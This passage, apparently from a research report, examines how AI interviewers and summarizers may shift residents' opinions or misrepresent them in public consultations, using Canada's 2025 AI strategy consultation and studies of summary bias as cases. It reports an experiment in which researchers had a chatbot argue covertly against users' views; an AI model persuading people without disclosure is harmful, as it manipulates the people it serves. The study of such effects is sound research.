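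The researchers compared these shifts with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Across the 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after people talked to a model as it had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues treat this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial, though whether the changed opinions are better is a separate question. The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together, while opinions spread out slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group.

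When researchers tell a model to persuade, the effects are much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people in the UK discussed a policy with a model that argued for one side. Their agreement moved about 14 points towards that side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters moved people by about 8 points. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the model's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

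Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues a case without saying so. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. For some of these voters, they told the chatbot to argue against the person's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, these arguments had moved support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against the person's view moved support by 21 points.

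The hidden version failed partly because the subject rarely came up, and the chatbot never mentioned it to 40% of the people in that group. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion in daily life. That conclusion is less reassuring for consultations, where the convener chooses the subject and everyone has to discuss it.

A smaller test in the same study comes closer to a slanted interview. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and instructed it either to present social media in a positive light or to give a balanced view. Here is how the result compares with the others that can be expressed in standard deviations:

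| Conversation | What the AI was told to do | Shift in answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration interview (Austin and colleagues) | Ask follow-ups without leading | 0.18 |
| Tariff interview (Austin and colleagues) | Ask follow-ups without leading | No clear shift |
| Basic income, eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Argue a side when the subject fitted in | 0.03 |
| Social media (Velez and colleagues) | Present a positive view | 0.17 |
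| Basic income, one conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Openly argue a side | 0.36 |

The immigration interview moved answers about as much as the one-sided conversation on social media, even though the AI had instructions not to lead people. The issues, questions and participants differed, and the interval around the immigration figure runs from about 0.07 to 0.29, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison suggests that a convener should not assume neutral instructions make an interview harmless.

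There is also good reason to expect neutral interviews to move people less than persuasion does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation's persuasive power closely tracked the number of factual claims in it. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An interviewer that sticks to questions makes few or no claims, so it can influence people mainly by choosing which considerations they think about.

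Occasional lapses would probably have little effect on the overall result. Suppose 5% of interviews contained pushback, as in the American experiment, and the pushback always went in the same direction and was as effective as deliberate persuasion. Opinions in those interviews would move by 14 points, but the average across all interviews would move by only 0.7 points. A mild slant in every interview is therefore a bigger risk than an open argument in a few of them.

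Participants may not be able to detect such a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. In Hewitt and colleagues' study, people rated conversations with GPT-5 lower than those with other models on most measures, including accuracy, yet GPT-5 influenced their views about as much. High ratings for impartiality, like those in the German study, are therefore weak evidence that an interviewer is impartial.

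Splitting residents among several models may not solve the problem either. Hewitt and colleagues found no overall significant differences in how six models, each from a different company, affected people's views. If AI interviewers are as similar in their effects as these discussion partners, a council that used all six would get similar results from each, and could easily mistake any slant the models share for its residents' opinion.

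## Selective emphasis: when an accurate summary misleads

Even if an AI interviewer has no effect on residents' opinions, the report on its interviews can still mislead the council. Selective emphasis means giving some views more or less room or force in a summary than the responses warrant. It works like emphasis framing, except that it influences the decision-maker instead of the respondent, and it doesn't require a single false sentence. A summary of the 100 high-street replies could distort them in four ways:

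- Omission: the summary leaves out disabled access, the main concern of 10 residents.
- Disproportionate space: it mentions every reason but spends most of its length on safety.
- Vague or wrong words for prevalence (the share of people who hold a view): "some residents fear for local trade" is true whether 2 residents wrote this or 90 did.
- Tone or position: a shopkeeper's "I'll be bankrupt by spring" becomes "concerns about footfall", or appears only in the last line.

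A checker can detect fabrication, such as a reported request for a cycle lane that no resident made, by searching the replies. The same search won't reveal selective emphasis, because the replies support each sentence in the summary. The checker also has to know how many replies support each sentence and which replies the summary leaves out. Prevalence words can involve either fault. If 30 out of 100 residents mentioned safety, "most residents mentioned safety" is false, while "many residents" is arguable.

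### A simple measure

To measure omission and disproportionate space, an analyst can compare each theme's share of the summary with its share of the responses. The score is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs:

D = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the share of the summary that deals with theme i, and rᵢ is that theme's share of the responses. The score is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if the summary deals only with things that nobody raised. Suppose a model writes ten sentences about the high-street replies:

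| Theme | Replies | Sentences | Difference in share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 30 | 4 | +0.10 |
| Cleaner air | 20 | 3 | +0.10 |
| Lost trade | 25 | 2 | −0.05 |
| Disabled access | 10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Undecided | 15 | 1 | −0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the score is 0.20, which means a fifth of the summary would have to change subject to match the replies. Supporters of the closure make up half of the residents but get seven of the ten sentences.

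The score doesn't show that the summary omits one group. A summary with five sentences on safety, two on air and one on each of the other three themes would also score 0.20 without leaving anyone out. Coding can also hide an omission. If an analyst merges lost trade and disabled access into "effects on shops and visitors", the original summary still scores 0.20, but every theme in the table now has at least one sentence. An analyst should therefore list the missing groups separately, using themes narrow enough to reveal them.

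Short summaries also score worse than long ones. The best score a three-sentence summary can get is 0.25, with one sentence each on safety, trade and air. It therefore makes sense to compare scores only for summaries of similar length. If people give several reasons each, the analyst has to count mentions instead of people, so someone who gives five reasons counts five times as much as someone who gives one. Wording and order don't affect the score, so changing "residents warned" to "residents mentioned" would leave it at 0.20.

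### Proportional and weighted representation

A score of zero is the right target only under proportional representation, where every reply deserves the same amount of space. Under weighted representation, some replies get more space, for example because the respondents have more at stake or make an unusually good argument.

Only a small group of residents worried about disabled access, but the closure might determine whether some of them can reach a chemist at all. For many of the residents who mentioned safety, it would mean a calmer walk to the shops. Suppose an official writes three sentences about disabled access, two each about safety, air and trade, and one about the undecided. That summary scores 0.20, the same as the summary that left out disabled access. The measure shows how far a summary departs from the counts, but not whether there was a good reason for doing so.

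Campaign letters raise a different problem. Suppose a traders' association persuades 100 more people to send the council identical letters about lost trade. Trade is now the subject of 125 out of 200 replies, and a summary that perfectly matched the original 100 would score about 0.38. If the council counts the identical letters as one, trade is the subject of 26 out of 101 replies, and its share barely changes. People who send a copied letter may mean every word, so ignoring 99 of them is hard to justify when the council wants to know how many people object, but much easier when it wants to know what arguments there are. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has pointed out that AI is good at detecting letter-writing campaigns, meadowlakeNOW reported, but the council would still have to decide how to count the copies.

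A strong argument may also come up only once, as when a single resident points out that the high street is the only route out of the ambulance station. If this is true, the council needs to know it, even though it makes up only 1% of the replies and a proportional summary would give it a tenth of a sentence. Giving it a full sentence would add about 0.09 to the score, which seems well worth it.

All this favours some weighting, but whoever sets the weights gains a lot of influence. An official who wants the closure could call child safety a grave matter and the traders' worries routine. Giving each view space in proportion to its share of the replies limits that freedom, but this is harder to justify in a consultation than in a random survey. People choose whether to reply, so a view found in 25% of the replies may not be held by 25% of the town. A reasonable compromise is to report in numbers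 how common each view is, give serious or novel points extra room in the prose, and explain why they get it.

### When a model estimates how common a view is

Vague prevalence words would be less of a problem if models chose them well. Austin and colleagues checked this on transcripts from their experiment on immigration and tariffs. They asked a model to list the major reasons people gave for each position and label how common each one was. They then had a model tag the reasons in each answer, and used the tags to calculate what share of answers gave each reason. They reviewed 300 of these tags and found 4 clearly wrong and 16 doubtful, so the shares are probably close to the truth.

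The researchers published one list, drawn at random, of reasons for supporting legal status for undocumented immigrants:

| Reason | Model's label | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Economic contribution | High | 43.7% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |
| Long-term residents | Medium | 14.1% |
| A better legalization process | Low | 13.8% |
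| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 6.7% |

The model labeled the most common reason, the lack of a criminal record, "medium", which contradicts its own statement that participants "frequently cited" it. It labeled family concerns "high", although fewer than one supporter in seven raised them, and a better legalization process "low", although supporters raised it about as often as family concerns. It also listed an eighth reason, security vetting, as "low", but the tagging step never used that category, probably because the criminal-record category already covered it.

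Overlapping categories may explain part of the mismatch. Family and humanitarian concerns are close to moral and ethical considerations, and their combined share could be as high as 44%. But that wouldn't explain why a reason given by almost half of the supporters was labeled only "medium". This is a single list from a model available in early 2025, and different runs produced anywhere from 1 to 16 reasons. Newer models may estimate better, but a model that labels prevalence while summarizing is probably relying on a general impression. A convener who needs to know how common a view is should have a person or a program count it.

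### Canada's AI strategy consultation

In October 2025, Canada's innovation department (ISED) gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. Its official report on the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), calls this the department's largest public consultation ever. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 open questions. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

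People complained about the survey before any model had processed the answers. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost recounts in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that more than 150 people and organizations signed an open letter asking Solomon to extend the deadline, change the task force and rewrite the survey. According to Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the group behind the letter considered the survey biased towards particular outcomes and said it would boycott the consultation. Its rival People's Consultation attracted 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026).

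The complaint about bias has some basis. ISED asked how to accelerate AI adoption and what support would make Canada's AI companies "own the podium", but not whether the country should adopt more AI. It invited people to discuss the risks of AI, but none of its questions mentioned job losses or environmental damage. The average participant answered fewer than 6 of the 26 questions, so each question received about 2,500 answers on average. A statement about what "respondents" wanted on one topic may therefore describe a minority of the participants.

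ISED analysed the answers with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it calls a classification pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and checked that the system had at least a 90% success rate in "categorizing responses into specific intents". ISED then paraphrased or copied some of the models' output in its report.

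ISED doesn't define success. If success means putting a response in the right category, the system could have misplaced up to about 6,500 responses. Scattered errors on that scale would do little harm, but a theme found in 5% of responses could disappear and the system would still meet the 90% standard. Even perfect sorting would not rule out selective emphasis, because someone still has to decide how much to write about each theme.

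ISED also doesn't explain why it needed four models. It may have had them vote, as in a British tool described by Computer Weekly that assigns a response to a theme only if a majority of several models agree. If so, it would have been useful to know how often ISED's models agreed, given how rarely four models chose the same themes for American comments on food stamps.

Outside researchers suggested how ISED could use the task force reports to help find "meaningful minority opinions" among the public's answers. This sounds like a form of weighted representation, and the aim is reasonable. But if a rare opinion counted as meaningful because an expert shared it, the experts' priorities would have affected which members of the public were mentioned. Critics had already accused the task force of leaning towards industry. ISED doesn't say how it applied the suggestion.

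### What Canada published

ISED published the public's answers and all 32 expert reports. Scassa says this openness made outside criticism possible and argues that it should become standard practice. But ISED did not release its prompts, its criteria for sorting responses, how it measured success or the number of responses on each theme. Elsewhere in the Canadian government, *AI-assisted feedback analysis*, a guide on Canada.ca, gives staff reusable prompts for analysing comments and makes them responsible for validating "themes and counts".

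Without counts, ISED had to use words to convey how common each view was. It wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, that worries about premature deployment "were widespread" and that "many" people warned of an AI bubble. The technology news site BetaKit objected that it was unclear who held these views or how many people did (*Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*).

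Percentages can mislead too if readers don't know what they are percentages of. The web page that accompanies the report, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, mentions "more than 11,000 Canadians" and then lists the sectors they came from, starting with technology at 35%. The full report shows that this is 35% of the 1,860 participants who named a sector. That makes 645 people, or less than 6% of all participants.

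The environment is one theme that received less emphasis as the text got shorter. ISED raised it in seven of its eight topic-by-topic summaries of the public's answers and named environmental degradation among the key concerns. The conclusion mentions it only in a phrase about using renewable energy for computing infrastructure, and the introduction's list of key themes omits it.

Scassa noticed a similar change on regulation. In the body of the report, respondents call for "meaningful" and "strict" regulation, but the conclusion refers to regulatory clarity, streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" on measures such as audits and certification. Scassa finds this consensus rather convenient for a government that was probably heading that way already. The conclusion still includes a call for strict liability laws, though.

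Scassa's colleague Michael Geist is more concerned about tone. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), he compares the expert reports with ISED's summary of them and argues that ISED softened blunt advice into "government-speak". Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and disadvantage Canadian companies, but ISED's summary presented trust in AI as a goal everyone shared. Some experts also feared that government grants had become counterproductive by shielding companies from the market. Geist could not find this argument in the summary.

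Geist relied on summaries by ChatGPT and Perplexity, and had asked both for areas of disagreement as well as major themes. That prompt will bring out more conflict than a request for themes alone, so it may partly explain the contrast with ISED's summary. But BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, for which journalists read all 32 reports, also found that the experts largely agreed on the problems but made varied, sometimes conflicting proposals. Geist is therefore probably right that ISED understated the disagreement.

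### Why a keyword count is also a frame

BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers by searching the public's answers for keywords. In BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided. It also broke the results down into four themes:

| Theme | Share of entries |
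| --- | --- |
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit's count is a useful check on the official report because it suggests that the environment came up more often than productivity. But BetaKit had to choose what to count, and those choices affect the result much as a question's wording does.

One decision was whether to count entries or words. Economic growth leads ethical harms by 3 percentage points in the count of entries, but by about 37% in the count of total mentions (more than 89,000 to 65,000). A newspaper could use the same search to report that the two concerns were nearly equal or that economic growth was far ahead.

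BetaKit also chose which words belonged to which theme, counting "automation" under productivity and "privacy" under ethical harms. A person who fears losing their job to automation would count towards productivity, and one who praises Canada's privacy laws would count towards harms. "AI won't bring economic growth" would presumably count as a mention of growth. BetaKit took its four themes from ISED's summary, so the search could not reveal a theme that ISED had missed.

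Much of the respondents' vocabulary came from the survey. BetaKit's ten most common word families were ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment, talent, funding, training and education. ISED's questions had used some form of the first seven. "Ethics" came top, but ISED had asked how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded", and people often repeat a question's words when they answer it. ISED had used "environment" only in a question about the business environment. If BetaKit's list of environmental keywords included that word by itself, some of the 27% may not be about nature or the climate.

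Similar percentages of people can mention benefits and harms whether the public is divided or individuals have mixed feelings. For example, the percentages would match if everyone who mentioned either one mentioned both because they wanted economic growth with strong safeguards. To tell which is the case, someone would have to read a random sample of the answers and record each person's position.

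When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, the minister's office pointed to the summary and the data but did not answer the question. Even so, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls the government's approach "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". Many participants may have wanted that, but they were volunteers answering questions about how to expand AI, and "pragmatic and prudent" could describe almost any policy.

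ISED does not appear to have released more of its method since then. Its record for the dataset of public answers lists no guide to the data and no planned updates. From July to September 2026, the department ran another consultation, on AI transparency. ISED told participants in *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) that it might use AI tools to process their feedback, depending on how much it received, but did not say which tools or how it would use them.

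## Tests of language models as summarizers of opinion

Staff edited the models' text in ISED's report, so readers can't tell how much of any slant came from the models. Researchers can measure this more directly by giving a model a known set of opinions and checking how well its summary captures each one.

### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset for this purpose called DeliberationBank. They worked in five steps:

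1. They asked 3,000 Americans for an opinion in their own words, 300 on each of ten questions. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The others were open, such as how AI has changed people's lives.
2. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.
3. A further 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary from 1 to 5. They rated how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.
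4. The researchers used 3,600 of these responses to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict all four ratings from a question, an opinion and a summary.
5. Eighteen models summarized the original opinions in batches of 10 to 300, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in the batch.

The first of the four ratings, the representativeness score, measures how well a summary captures one person's stated opinion. The models were told only to write "an overall summary" and to use percentages if they gave any statistics. The prompt had no instructions to count opinions or include minority views.

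Average scores across the four ratings ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the original five-point scale, where 3 means neutral and 4 means slightly good. The GPT-5 and Claude 4 models scored highest, but Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was close behind them and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A convener would probably gain little by switching from one good model to another.

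Scores rose as the batch grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues see this as a failure to use larger batches. It could also mean that the first 100 people had already raised most of the ideas, so the next 200 added little to summarize.

The reliability of these scores depends on the judge. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with human ratings it had not seen in training, so they explain a little under a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Some of the remaining variation arises because two people with the same opinion can rate the same summary differently. Ordinary language models did worse as judges, and the best of them reached only about 0.20. With five worked examples in its prompt, though, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge.

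The judge did much worse on unfamiliar topics. Its correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working. Researchers can reasonably use the judge to compare averages on its ten original questions, but it isn't reliable enough to grade a council's report on a new topic, such as its high street.

### How minority opinions fare

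To test whether summaries neglect minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would be good or bad for the United States, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. To identify minorities, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and separately used software to flag the roughly 10% of opinions whose meaning was most unlike that of neighbouring opinions. One flagged opinion was that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and another came from a person who uses AI to brew kombucha.

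In both cases, the minority got lower representativeness scores than everyone else:

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who said their opinion was unusual | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions that software flagged as unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random groups of the same size as the flagged group | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The random groups show that the small size of the minority groups does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers applied the software to all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, and no model's average was below 0.031.

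A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and 0.036 is about 0.3 points. These differences are modest, but only 0.07 separated the best model overall from the worst. For people who feel they are in a minority, having that view on tariffs could be about as much of a disadvantage as getting the worst of the 18 models rather than the best.

The two methods mostly picked out different people. On each question, fewer than 10% of either group were in both. The overlap on tariffs seems to have been about 18 people out of 1,000, when about 12 would be expected by chance. Feeling alone in an opinion therefore has little to do with having an unusual argument. One person who claimed a minority view on tariffs had written that they weren't sure of the effect and that more data was needed, which many others had also said.

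Neither group is quite what people usually mean by a minority, such as the losing side in a vote. On tariffs, the software searched for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so it didn't treat the smaller side as a minority. The study therefore provides more evidence about unusual reasons than about unpopular positions.

The gap doesn't prove that the models were unfair either. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its share would also say less about rare ones, and a report on AI can reasonably leave out comments about kombucha. DeliberationJudge may also give low scores to odd or hesitant opinions whatever the summary contains, because its training data included few of them. Researchers could check this by writing summaries that cover such opinions fully and seeing whether the scores recover. But a judge that predicts ratings imperfectly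 tends to predict values close to the average, so the gap in real people's ratings could be larger than 0.08.

### Who gets lost in a long debate

Earlier versions of the DeliberationBank study reported that summaries were sensitive to the order of the opinions. In the March 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model, which each summarized 500 and then 1,000 opinions. People's scores showed no consistent relationship with where their opinions appeared in the list. The older claim is still being repeated, partly because the paper's abstract still warns of order bias. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* repeated it in September 2026.

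*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found strong order effects in a study of the European Parliament. It used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, and five models summarized each debate. A separate model then extracted the content about each speaker from the summary alone. Software compared this content with the original speech and scored it from 0 to 1. Three experts checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

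The researchers scored speakers one at a time because standard measures can miss serious mistakes. In an invented debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72 on a standard whole-text measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. Scoring by speaker reversed the ranking, with the swapped summary at 0.50 and the paraphrase at 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to show how a speaker's score depends on when they spoke. Their published coefficients imply these scores when a model summarizes the whole debate in one step:

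| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two small models often entirely ignored people who spoke in the middle of the debate. The paper describes GPT-5 as an exception to the order bias in one place and as an example of it in another. GPT-5's coefficients suggest that its attention to speakers declined mildly over the debate, without the sharp drop in the middle that the Claude models show. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference.

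Some of this uneven coverage could be justified, because European Parliament debates usually open with the member responsible for the proposal and the main party speakers, and often end with a reply from the European Commission. A human reporter might also say less about the middle. But that wouldn't explain why the Claude models favoured the start and the small models favoured the end of the same debates. Shuffling the speeches before summarizing them would separate the effect of a speech's importance from the effect of its position.

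The parliamentary and DeliberationBank results may not conflict. A parliamentary summary has to attribute views to named people, while a consultation summary only has to include the views. If the 400th resident's point about parking also appears in 30 other replies, it will probably be included wherever it comes in the list. GPT-5 mini, which showed no order effect in DeliberationBank, is also closely related to the model with the mildest effect in the parliamentary study. In a consultation, the risk of a point being left out because of its position is greatest when only one or two people make it, and averages over 1,000 opinions could easily hide this.

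Cunningham and colleagues also compared languages, using both the original transcripts and the Parliament's official English translations. Summaries were less faithful to speakers whose languages have less text online, even when the model worked from the translation. The translations may already have lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The scoring software is also weaker in those languages, so part of the gap may come from the measurement. Both possibilities make it hard to attribute the gap to the summarizing models, and speaking order had a larger effect.

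In the third comparison, between parties, the researchers allowed for speaking order and found that speakers from left-of-centre groups tended to get better scores, most clearly with the Claude models. The summaries included more of what these speakers had said, and there was little sign that they attributed false statements to anyone. With Phi-4, the difference appeared only when the model first summarized each speech separately, because when it summarized a debate in one step it left out too many speakers from every party. These results are a reason to check for political slant, but the comparison did not adjust for how long, clear or specific the speeches were. If left-of-centre members made more concrete proposals in these 50 debates, a neutral summarizer might also have included more of what they said.

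### Changes in framing and tone

A summary can include everyone's views and still change how the story reads. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often this happens in 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC news articles. They counted a summary as framed if it steered readers towards one interpretation, for example through loaded words, blame or selective emphasis. In their example, the human summary reported that burgers and sausages in South Africa had contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a model's summary said a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

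Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. To check the votes, experts labelled 320 of the summaries, and they agreed with the models fairly well (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had classified as framed and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct each system's framing rate. This correction also shrinks the differences between systems, so a 10-point difference in the models' votes becomes about 6 points.

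By this measure, about 53% of human-written summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science were framed. Nearly all of the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, had higher rates than the human writers on politics, and many did on health and science too. Smaller, older models often had lower rates, but partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any angle. Models trained on the BBC's own summaries had rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training, so framing is at least partly a matter of learned style.

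The comparison has two weaknesses. All 320 expert labels were for model-written summaries, and the three voting models may make different mistakes on human writing. The measure also records whether a summary has an angle but not whether the article had the same one, so a summary that calls something a scandal may only be repeating what the article said.

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, did compare summaries with their sources. They had models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86%. The increase came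 entirely from adding the last two models in this table:

| Model | Reviews with changed tone | Interviews with changed tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |

Most changes were a single step. The first four models turned positive into negative, or the reverse, in fewer than 1% of interviews and at most 4% of reviews. They also did not generally make reviews sound better. Three made about as many reviews less positive as more positive, and Phi-3 mini mostly made them less positive.

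Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. In the researchers' test of 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent mistakes on 8% of the sources and 8% of the summaries, about 15% of pairs would seem to change tone even if none had. The true figure is lower, because its mistakes on a review and its summary are unlikely to be fully independent, but it is still close to the rates for the best models. Interviews are harder to label, because several people may speak in different tones and the method allows only one label per interview. The 26% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often the overall tone changed.

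The same study found that about 10% of summaries were clearly closer to the first third of the source than to the middle. A peer reviewer objected that choosing what to stress is a normal part of summarizing. Alessa and colleagues replied that every part of an interview is equally valid, but the area chair (the academic overseeing the reviews) pointed out that there would then be no point in summarizing it. The reviewer's objection is weaker for public consultations, where the position of a resident's reply in the file has nothing to do with its value.

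AI summaries in real products show more specific patterns. *Soft Deception by Design*, an analysis of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that they sounded more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. Fake reviews tend to resemble one another, so they create more of the common themes that a summarizer picks out. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers had to use stand-ins such as whether Amazon itself sold the product. If they are right, a letter-writing campaign could skew a summary in the same way, even if the letters differed enough to escape a check for exact copies.

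### What slanted summaries do to readers

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. They showed 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

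The difference of 32 points is large because the researchers chose extreme examples, in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. With the four models in the earlier version of the study, this happened to only about 4% of reviews. If those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, purchases across all products would rise by about 1.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that a change of tone can affect purchases, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a typical summary.

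Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a larger test on public issues. Their 2,004 participants saw mock search results on disputed health topics. Some of the pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. These were the differences from the group without a summary, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
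| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

People who read opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their attitudes. Each shift was larger than the 0.17 that a one-sided chatbot conversation about social media produced in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Policy support, the outcome closest to what a council wants to know, clearly moved only when the summary stressed harms. But the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ statistically significantly, so it would be premature to conclude that only summaries that stress harms change policy support.

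Attitudes also moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle, but intentions and policy support did not clearly do the same. The benefit summaries had more influence on people who trusted AI and on those who knew less about the issue. The study compared these summaries with no summary, so some of the effect may come from learning new facts. A third, balanced summary would have shown how much came from the slant.

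Small changes in wording have less certain effects. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were true. A model had reworded many of the claims, for instance to sound emotional or prestigious. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims, though this result was barely statistically significant. It had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. Framing had more influence on people who felt familiar with the topic, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for their benefit summaries.

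These experiments tested members of the public, who had little reason to examine a summary closely. An official who knows the subject might be harder to sway. But a minister who reads only a one-page summary of 50,000 replies has no independent impression of them, and is in much the same position as someone glancing at the top of a search page.

### Do people write better summaries?

These faults would be easier to judge if we knew how often human summarizers have them. DeliberationBank, the parliamentary study and the study of changed tone all lack human-written summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues conceded this to their reviewers, but argued that human summaries are not feasible at the scale people use AI, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. This argument is reasonable for product reviews, but governments have long paid officials to read consultation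 replies and need to know whether switching to AI makes the reports better or worse.

*Frame In, Frame Out* includes a human baseline, and the stronger models did worse than the BBC's writers on politics. The writers' own framing rate was about 53%, so human summaries shouldn't be assumed to be neutral. Officials summarizing a consultation might have a lower rate because, unlike journalists, they shouldn't be writing to catch the reader's attention.

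Comparisons in other fields suggest that experts have a small advantage at most. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of medical research by ten specialists with those of three models. The specialists' summaries scored slightly higher overall, and headache specialists ranked them first 52% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet's summaries were about as good, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did worse on several measures. With only 50 sets of ratings, the study provides little evidence about small differences. Medical summaries also have a standard of correctness that summaries of opinion lack.

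*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compared six Swiss parties' press releases on 12 ballot proposals with short statements that a model wrote to bridge differences within each party. The model's statements generally covered more of the range of views. The comparison was unfair, however, because parties write press releases to present a united front and so leave out internal disagreements. The study also used AI to simulate the lawmakers whose views the statements had to cover.

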